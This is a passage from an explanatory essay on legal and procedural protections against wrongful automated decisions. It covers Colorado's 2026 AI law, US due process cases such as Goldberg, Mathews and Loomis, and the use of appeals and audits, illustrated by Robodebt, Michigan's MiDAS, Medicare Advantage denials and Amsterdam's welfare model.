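These laws would help Omar get reasons for the refusal and correct errors in his record. If the bank had relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would let him obtain a copy and dispute the £9,000 debt, and the reporting company would have to investigate. But he would have no right to a hearing at the bank, and correcting the report would not oblige the bank to reconsider its refusal, so he might have to apply again.

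### Colorado's re-enacted law

Colorado has gone further than federal law. It passed a broad AI statute in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before the original statute's main duties took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it.

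Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that "materially influence" important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. A system can meet this test even if a person makes the final decision. Developers must describe a system's known limitations to the organisations that use it, but the law does not require a particular level of accuracy.

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out what kinds of personal data it used and where they came from. The person can then ask to correct false data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome, must consider any relevant primary evidence available, and may not simply default to the system's output. This suits Nora unusually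 well, because her payslips are primary evidence that the reviewer would have to consider.

The exceptions weaken this protection considerably. An organisation must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and people cannot demand that it correct predictions or scores. It may withhold trade secrets but must say when it does. Unlike EU law, this law does not require the organisation to submit the disputed information to a regulator or court that could decide whether the secrecy is justified.

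The law also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. Nora's agency could argue that its screening falls under this exception. She could reply that many overpayments are innocent mistakes, and that suspending a benefit is a decision about eligibility whatever led to it. It is also unclear how far the law binds a public agency that runs its own system, because the law's duties apply to those "doing business in Colorado".

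Even if she won these arguments, Nora could not sue under the new law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and he or she must usually first give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in 2026–27, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. But the law leaves existing rights in place, and Nora's strongest claim to a hearing against a public agency would come from the US Constitution.

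## Due process for the typical case and for the exception

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution bar the federal government and the states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without *due process of law*. If Nora's agency were American, it would owe her certain procedures before or after stopping her payments. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s largely determine how much she could demand. In the first, the Court started from what a wrongful suspension does to a claimant, and in the second, from how well a procedure works for most people.

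### A hearing before the money stops

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to lose them. Officials stopped payments to one of them, Juan DeJesus, because he refused treatment for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. Under the city's rules, a recipient had seven days to ask a senior official for a review and could send that official a written statement. The recipient could appear in person only at a hearing held after the payments had stopped.

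The Court held that this was not enough. Before ending welfare payments, a state had to let the recipient present her case orally to the person deciding it, question any witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she could get one. The official had to be impartial, rely only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons. The Court explained that stopping welfare during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It also thought many recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves by letter.

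Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that states would have to keep paying people who were not entitled to the money, including some who had committed fraud, and could seldom get it back. He also complained that the majority had simply weighed one interest against another, and that nobody could tell how the Court would weigh such interests next time.

### Three factors and the generality of cases

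Six years after *Goldberg*, the Court struck a different balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, with Powell (1976) writing for the majority. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. It gave him its reasons and invited a reply, and he wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back. The agency ended his benefits anyway, and he sued for the kind of hearing that *Goldberg* required.

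Powell identified three factors that courts should weigh:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court decided, by six votes to two, that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his payments stopped. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so the typical recipient had less to lose than someone on welfare. The decisions were usually based on doctors' reports, which are easier to assess on paper than a person's honesty. Eldridge could also see his file, and if he won a later hearing he would receive all the money he had missed. A decision from that hearing would have taken more than a year.

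Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Powell accepted that a mistake could cause significant hardship, but wrote that the rules of procedure depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." A procedure can therefore satisfy the Constitution much as a system can satisfy a marginal guarantee, by working well enough on average.

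### A reversal rate of 3.3% or 58.6%

The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Officials reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants appealed after an initial reconsideration, but the overall reversal rate was 3.3%.

Nora's agency could produce a similar range. Suppose it suspends all 3,760 flagged claimants, 300 of them appeal and 240 win. Reversals are then 80% of appeals, 6.4% of suspensions or 0.24% of claimants, yet the agency was wrong about 52% of the people it suspended. Using either of the lower figures as an error rate assumes that everyone who did not appeal was correctly suspended. The 80% figure covers only people who appealed, who probably had stronger cases than the rest.

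Another reason Powell discounted the figures was that claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, and doctors carried out fresh examinations in about 30–40% of appealed cases. A reversal therefore did not prove that the first official had misjudged the evidence available at the time. This is a good defence of the official but a weaker answer to the claimant, since evidence that overturns a decision later might have prevented it if the agency had gathered it sooner. In a disability case, though, this supports an earlier medical examination more than an oral hearing.

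### Weighing the factors for Nora's agency

Nora's benefit depends on her income, so her interest is closer to the New York recipients' than to Eldridge's. The risk of error is also high, and her payslips could show whether the agency had made a mistake. The remaining factor is cost.

Suppose a payslip check costs £20 per flagged claimant and takes one month, while a full hearing costs £200 and takes three. The agency keeps paying claimants during either process, and loses £100 a month on each overpaid claimant. A wrongful suspension costs an honest claimant £600, as in the earlier example, and either safeguard would prevent all wrongful suspensions.

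| | Regular earnings | Irregular earnings | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claimants | 2,502 | 1,258 | 3,760 |
| Harm prevented | £529,200 | £646,800 | £1,176,000 |
| Cost of payslip checks | £212,040 | £43,160 | £255,200 |
| Cost of full hearings | £986,400 | £305,600 | £1,292,000 |

On these figures, the agency should check payslips before suspending anyone, but full hearings for everyone would cost more than the harm they prevented. Courts do not calculate this precisely. Powell declined to estimate the cost of hearings for disabled workers and said that money alone could not decide the matter. In *Goldberg*, the Court thought a welfare recipient's need clearly outweighed the state's wish to avoid extra expense, so it might have required hearings even at this cost.

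### Procedures for people who are not typical

The table also illustrates a common criticism of *Mathews*. Some identifiable groups fall between the typical claimant and the rare exception, and they need different procedures because they have more to lose, have more complicated cases or find the standard process harder to use. Critics want courts to weigh the three factors separately for such groups. Full hearings fail the test when all claimants are considered together, but for people with irregular earnings they would prevent more than twice as much harm as they cost. Powell's opinion gives this approach some support by repeating *Goldberg*'s requirement that procedures suit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard".

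Technology can also change the balance by making a safeguard cheaper. *Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin 2012) describes three lawsuits over New York's debt collection rules. In 1983 Cynthia McCahey lost access to her bank account for four and a half months, although it held only welfare money that creditors could not legally take. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985. By the time Dennis Mayers sued in 2003, banks received many benefits electronically, tagged as benefits. A judge weighed the factors again and found that checking for protected money before freezing an account would now cost very little. New York changed its law in 2008, before the case reached a final judgment.

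The same reasoning would apply to a benefits agency that can look up payroll records in seconds. Parkin argues that welfare hearings have hardly changed since the 1970s, although automated decisions are hard to challenge and more recipients now have jobs. His suggestions include more openness about automated decisions and more flexible hearing times. Flexible times would help Nora, who might otherwise have to miss a shift to defend her benefit.

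Separate procedures for each group would still deny a hearing to the 882 honest claimants with regular earnings whom the system flags, although a wrongful suspension would hurt each of them as much as it hurts Nora. Someone would also have to choose the groups. A payslip check for everyone avoids that choice and costs less. Once the agency has introduced it, a full hearing would prevent much less additional harm.

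### The score that may inform a sentence

Eric Loomis objected to evidence about groups rather than to procedures designed for groups. In 2013 Wisconsin charged him with five crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, the reoffending tool discussed earlier. Loomis scored as high risk on all three COMPAS scales, which cover misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

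Loomis argued that the scores violated due process because the developer's secrecy prevented him from checking their accuracy, because the scores described a group instead of him, and because they took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016). The court reasoned that Loomis could verify the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as the number of times police had arrested him. He could also present other information to show that the scores were wrong. But he could not find out how the program weighed his answers or test whether it had combined them correctly.

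Bradley accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people. Wisconsin's corrections department had warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision could score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. Bradley concluded that a judge could still consider a score alongside other evidence, because more information helps produce an individualized sentence. The score could not determine whether an offender went to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether he could be supervised safely in the community. The judge also had to give reasons for the sentence that were independent of the score.

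Bradley answered the objection to using sex by appealing to accuracy across the population. Men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify members of both groups. This explains why the developer might include sex, but a man whose score rises because of other men's crimes can still ask what those crimes have to do with his sentence.

The court required future reports to warn judges that:

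- the developer keeps the method secret;
- the scores identify groups, not individuals;
- some studies suggest that the tool may disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings help a defendant little. His lawyer can quote them, but they do not show whether his score is too high or by how much. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicts that the warnings will not help judges much either, because they do not mention how serious the criticisms are, and judges cannot tell how far to discount a score whose method they have never seen. People also tend to stay close to the first number they see, even when they know it is unreliable.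 The comment suggests excluding tools with secret methods, or limiting their use until researchers have studied them more.

The duty to give independent reasons is more useful, because a higher court can check whether the judge gave any. It did not help Loomis, because the judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. If the judge was right, the score did Loomis no harm but was also unnecessary. If the score influenced the judge without his noticing, he could not have reported it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a written submission from the developer even though they did not understand how COMPAS worked.

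### Teachers whose scores no one could check

A federal court in Texas was less tolerant of secrecy in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated teachers partly by a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their students' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. A private company calculated the scores with secret software, so neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce them. Correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, which gave the district a reason not to correct individual mistakes promptly.

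The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim before trial. He accepted that the company could keep its trade secrets, but said the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

This goes further than *Loomis*, because a teacher who can check only the inputs cannot detect a mistake in the calculation. It would only partly help Nora, because reproducing her score would not show whether the agency had overpaid her.

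### A right to a better machine

Proving that an automated decision about one person is wrong does not show that the law should give everyone a human reviewer. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check. A conscientious employee looked into the result and found that the system had flagged her by mistake. Huq thinks the case is misleading as an argument for human review. In his view, the main question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not whether it made a mistake about her.

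Huq points out that American courts have avoided recognising a personal right to a correct verdict, even in criminal cases. They ask whether the whole process keeps the risk of error acceptably low. If human review raises that risk, Huq calls it "undue process". He cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. He also notes that differences between judges' sentences grew after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from federal sentencing guidelines.

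Huq argues that limiting review to people who lose would not solve the problem. Undeserving applicants would appeal too, and the people most likely to appeal might be those with the most money or education rather than the strongest cases. Reviewers would sometimes believe the wrong person, and a benefit paid by mistake could have gone to someone in need. He would rather spend the money on audits and better data.

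Huq's evidence mostly concerns predictions of future crime, which no document can settle in advance, whereas Nora's case is about a past payment. Suppose officials read the payslips of all 3,760 flagged claimants and misjudge 5% of them. They would wrongly suspend 98 honest people instead of 1,960, and miss only 90 more overpaid claimants. If the officials had only the record the model had already used, his warning would be much more persuasive.

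Huq also argues that new facts often do not matter, because many legal rules depend on a fixed list of facts. But Nora's earnings are already on the list, and she says that the agency has them wrong.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual performance standards. He leaves open exactly what due process, privacy and equality would require of it. His sense of "well-calibrated" is therefore broader than the statistical one described earlier.

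An individual can hold a right to a property of a system. Huq notes that American courts let people challenge official acts that breach the separation of powers, even if a properly organised government could have treated them the same way. Nora could similarly sue because the agency had trained its model on bad data. If she won, the agency might have to retrain the model, which could protect her next month. But the agency could respect this right completely and still suspend her by mistake, because the right would not entitle her to a correct decision or to an answer about her own case. She would need a separate right to correction for that.

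### Being heard when it changes nothing

Some legal scholars think that people should have a hearing even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Jerry Mashaw connects the chance to explain one's actions with self-worth. Frank Michelman sees value in being told why an official is treating one unfavourably and in having a part in the decision. T. R. S. Allan thinks that participation respects people as equal citizens with moral responsibility, and that the law's moral claim to their allegiance depends on it. On these views, an overpaid claimant has as strong a claim to a hearing as Nora, and a lower error rate would not weaken either claim.

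Huq replies that a hearing can be humiliating too. A claimant may have to discuss her failings with a powerful stranger who dislikes her, whereas a machine does not judge her character. Many defendants also find a criminal trial as baffling as an algorithm. Huq suspects the demand for a human may be little more than a preference about how to deal with the state, and one that later generations might not share. He admits he may not have a complete answer to Allan.

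These are good reasons not to force a hearing on anyone, but *Goldberg* gave recipients an opportunity they could decline. Nora could choose a short online form, while another claimant might want to speak to someone. The risk of humiliation is also a reason to train officials better. Huq is more persuasive when he points out that the state often acts without hearing the people it affects, as when a legislature cuts a benefit for everyone. The argument from dignity therefore has to explain why a suspension is different. One answer is that the agency is making a claim about what Nora herself earned and received, which she is in a good position to dispute.

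The argument rules out a hearing before an employee who cannot change the decision, because that would treat Nora's answer as irrelevant. It does not settle how elaborate the hearing should be or how much the state should spend on it. In both *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, the Court said that people must have a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". For someone whose rent is due, a telephone call in the first week with an official who can restore her payment may help more than a formal hearing a year later.

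## What appeals, human reviewers and audits correct

A hearing can restore Nora's payment only if she asks for one. Suppose the agency suspends all 3,760 flagged claimants, 1,960 of whom are honest. If 10% of the honest claimants appeal and 80% of those win, 157 people get their money back. About 1,800 (92%) of the wrongful suspensions would remain, even if the appeals process were quick and impartial.

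The agency can also look for mistakes itself. It can *audit* its decisions by checking a random sample, or have an official review each flag before anything happens to the claimant.

### What each check can find

An appeal identifies a particular mistake and the person it harmed, and it brings in evidence the agency may not have. But it works only for people who understand the decision and have time to challenge it. It also misses errors in the claimant's favour, since none of the 200 overpaid people whom the system cleared will appeal.

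Auditors can estimate the error rate without waiting for anyone to complain. If they checked the payslips for a random sample of 400 of the 3,760 suspensions, they would expect to find about 209 wrongful ones, and their estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But they would have identified only 11% of the people wrongly suspended. Auditors can also sample the claimants the system cleared, but only one in 481 of them is overpaid, so a small sample might find none.

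A reviewer who sees every flag could in principle catch every wrongful one, but only with evidence the system did not use, such as payslips.

### Why successful appeals do not measure the error rate

Two agencies can have the same success rate on appeal but very different error rates. For example, another agency could make a tenth as many wrongful suspensions as Nora's but have every one of them appealed.

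| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 3,760 | 3,760 |
| Wrongly suspended | 1,960 (52%) | 196 (5%) |
| Honest people who appeal | 196 | 196 |
| Overpaid people who appeal | 36 | 36 |
| Successful appeals | 157 (68%) | 157 (68%) |
| Wrongful suspensions that stand | 1,803 | 39 |

Anyone who saw only the appeals could not tell the two agencies apart.

The first agency's figures resemble those of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public health insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require *prior authorization*, which is approval for a treatment before the patient receives it. Staff, contractors and software all contribute to these decisions, and the published totals do not separate them. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers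 at least partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, at least in part. In 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests in Medicare Advantage and two other insurance markets.

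An earlier audit suggests that the error rate is much lower than 80.7%. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly denied about 3.3 million requests in 2024. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) estimates that 13% of the prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019 were for requests that met Medicare's rules. Federal inspectors took a random sample of 250 from the 12,273 denials issued that week. Billing experts checked the eligible cases against the rules, and doctors examined those that depended on medical need.

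The two figures cover different patients and are based on different evidence. The inspectors used the records the insurer supplied, whereas people who appeal, as in *Mathews*, can add new documents. The 13% may therefore leave out some patients who were entitled to treatment but whose records did not yet show it.

The audit also found that roughly ten in every thirteen mistaken denials still stood after three months. Insurers had reversed the rest, which amounted to 3% of all denials. In the sample, every appeal of a mistaken denial ended in approval, so appeals worked well for the people who used them. The audit itself could not help many of the others, because it covered at most 250 files and the inspectors estimated that insurers had made 1,631 mistaken denials that week.

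The same inspectors later studied requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026) reports that 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests, patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of those. AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspectors' view that this "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". The overturn rate is a good reason to audit the 82% of denials that were not appealed, but it can't be used to estimate how many of them an audit would find to be wrong.

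### One wrong assumption in thousands of cases

Appeals work least well when one faulty assumption causes many errors, because each person has to refute it separately. The best-known example is Robodebt, the Australian income-averaging scheme described earlier. Averaging was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

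Some people challenged their Robodebt debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases. A ruling could cancel one person's debt while the department kept using the same method on everyone else. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, three years after heavy public criticism began. In 2020, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging, including those of people who had never appealed.

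Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS decided many cases without human involvement. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes how the unemployment agency later re-examined the fraud findings from this period. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Officials reviewed the other 62,784, which nobody had appealed.

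| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Without the review, some 44,000 unjustified findings of fraud would have remained. In most of these cases, the agency concluded that the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud.

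The complete review found a terrible error rate, though a lower one than earlier reports had given. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives the system's error rate as 92%, apparently because the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 93% from a review of some of the cases.

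### Whether people improve on a score

In the Michigan figures, cases handled by investigators had half the error rate of the others, but the investigators may not have caused the difference, because cases were not assigned at random and theirs may have been stronger from the start. Many errors also survived staff involvement, because a human reviewer who applies the same faulty rule as the computer reaches the same wrong answer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits.

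People can also rely too heavily on a score when they have better information. *Supervising Automated Decisions*, a chapter in a 2023 book on automated banks and states, describes a 1943 study in which the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared forecasts of 162 students' grades. A formula using only school rank and an aptitude test did slightly better than counsellors who had also interviewed the students. The two measures explained 31% of the variation in grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' forecasts, so the counsellors gave them too much weight.

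Modern experiments have found similar problems. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone and were poor at judging its accuracy. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the system and to hurt when the system was better.

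A study of real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate, and a technical fault gave some cases the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Staff could check the score against the call itself and other records, which online workers who see only a short description of a defendant cannot do.

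*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that letting an official override a prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient to make its use just. It treats predictions of what a person will do separately from predictions of other facts, such as whether two DNA samples match. For the second kind, it says officials should rely on a tool consistently if tests show that it is at least as accurate as people and spreads its errors acceptably. If the tool is worse, they should not use it, because they cannot tell which of its predictions to correct.

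Other predictions concern a person's future conduct, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. For these, the chapter adds conditions much like Jorgensen's. The prediction must rest only on the person's own past actions, and she must have had a fair chance to learn what those actions could lead to. If a score depends on her parents' separation, the judge should give it no weight, rather than just a little less.

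The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. A tool can be more accurate than people overall and still make mistakes that an official with other information would recognise, as the staff in Allegheny County did. The chapter allows officials to weigh a prediction alongside other evidence, such as Nora's payslips. Laws that require human intervention will help her only if the person who intervenes can weigh that evidence.

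### Amsterdam's test of its own system

An agency can also audit a system before relying on it, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications on 15 features to decide which to investigate. *Researchworthiness*, the municipality's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, describes three human steps after a flag: one employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third decided. These steps could prevent a wrongful refusal, but an honest applicant might still have to hand over bank statements or let an investigator into her home.

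The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was almost twice as likely to flag people wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality. Developers reweighted the past cases used in training, and most of this difference disappeared in a new test.

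Bias reappeared when the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the revised model in 2023. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the original pattern. With so few applications, chance may explain part of the change, but the earlier test had clearly not guaranteed fair treatment in live use. The city ended the project in November 2023.

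An audit finds only the differences auditors look for. Lighthouse Reports checked how the model treated parents, which the city had not done, and found that the model was more likely to flag them wrongly and that the attempt to correct the bias against migrants had made this worse.

The city had also audited its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before replacing them. Like the model, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it therefore returned to a process with known biases. The audit justified stopping the model, but it was equally a reason to examine the caseworkers' decisions.

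### Managing quality across a whole caseload

Jerry Mashaw defended hearings partly for the sake of people's self-worth, but he thought welfare agencies could not rely on them for accuracy. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), he argued that few claimants appeal, that those who do are not typical, and that an agency may learn nothing about its other decisions from a reversal. He wanted agencies to manage accuracy, fairness and speed across the whole caseload by sampling decisions, measuring errors and correcting their causes. On this view, an agency that provides good hearings but never checks its ordinary decisions does not satisfy due process.

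Quality checks may not reduce appeals or reversals. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly selected draft decisions for a separate team of lawyers to check. If they found a legal error, they alerted the judge before the decision went out. Because the selection was random, Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus could measure the effect of the checks by comparing the checked decisions with the rest. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), which covered nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, they found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a higher court reversed the Board.

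They blame the way the Board measured success. It used the same programme to report its accuracy, so every error the team recorded made the Board look worse. A lenient standard kept the reported accuracy high but let through mistakes that courts later corrected. Nora's agency would face the same temptation if the managers responsible for its 97.8% figure also decided what counted as an error, whereas an outside auditor would have less reason to be lenient.

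*Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), by the same four scholars, discusses a more promising approach from Social Security disability cases. The body that reviews judges' decisions began recording, in a form that staff could count, why it sent cases back. Managers could then see which mistakes recurred and train judges to avoid them, and judges could look up the problems in their own decisions. The evidence that this improved decisions is weaker than the evidence against the veterans' programme, because there was no comparable random selection. But with this approach, each successful appeal also provides information about cases that nobody appealed.

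### When one appeal should reopen many cases

A benefits agency could combine appeals and audits in the same way. It would record why each appeal succeeded, for example because of a wrong earnings figure, a missing document or a misapplied rule. When a reason recurred, auditors would check a sample of similar cases, including ones nobody had appealed. If they confirmed a shared cause, the agency would reopen every case it might have affected.

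Suppose Nora wins her appeal because the software counted two pay packets received in the same month as one month's wages. The fault is likely to affect other people with irregular earnings. At £20 per payslip check, the agency could check all 1,258 flagged people in that group for £25,160 and restore payments to all 1,078 honest ones, whatever had caused the errors. If it waited for appeals, and a tenth of the honest people appealed and four fifths of those won, it would restore payments to only 86.

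Reviewing a single case can reveal a fault that affects others. When federal inspectors asked a Medicare Advantage insurer about one unpaid physiotherapy bill, the insurer found that its software had selected the wrong taxpayer number for the provider. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that the same fault may have affected 163 other payment requests.

Auditors should still draw part of their sample at random from all decisions. If they looked only where appeals had succeeded, they would miss groups who rarely appeal. In Michigan, the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds. A low number of appeals from such a group would not show how well the agency had treated it.

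Reopening old cases also requires a rule for missing evidence. In its review, Michigan reversed findings based on quarterly averages unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers were slow to do. This rule probably benefited some people who had claimed too much. But if the agency had instead asked every claimant for old payslips, its mistakes would have stood against anyone who had thrown theirs away.

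Some errors have no shared cause. If an employee typed £1,000 instead of £800 into Nora's record, no pattern in other people's appeals would reveal it, and a random audit would probably miss her file. She would need an official to check her payslips before the suspension, or an appeal soon after it.
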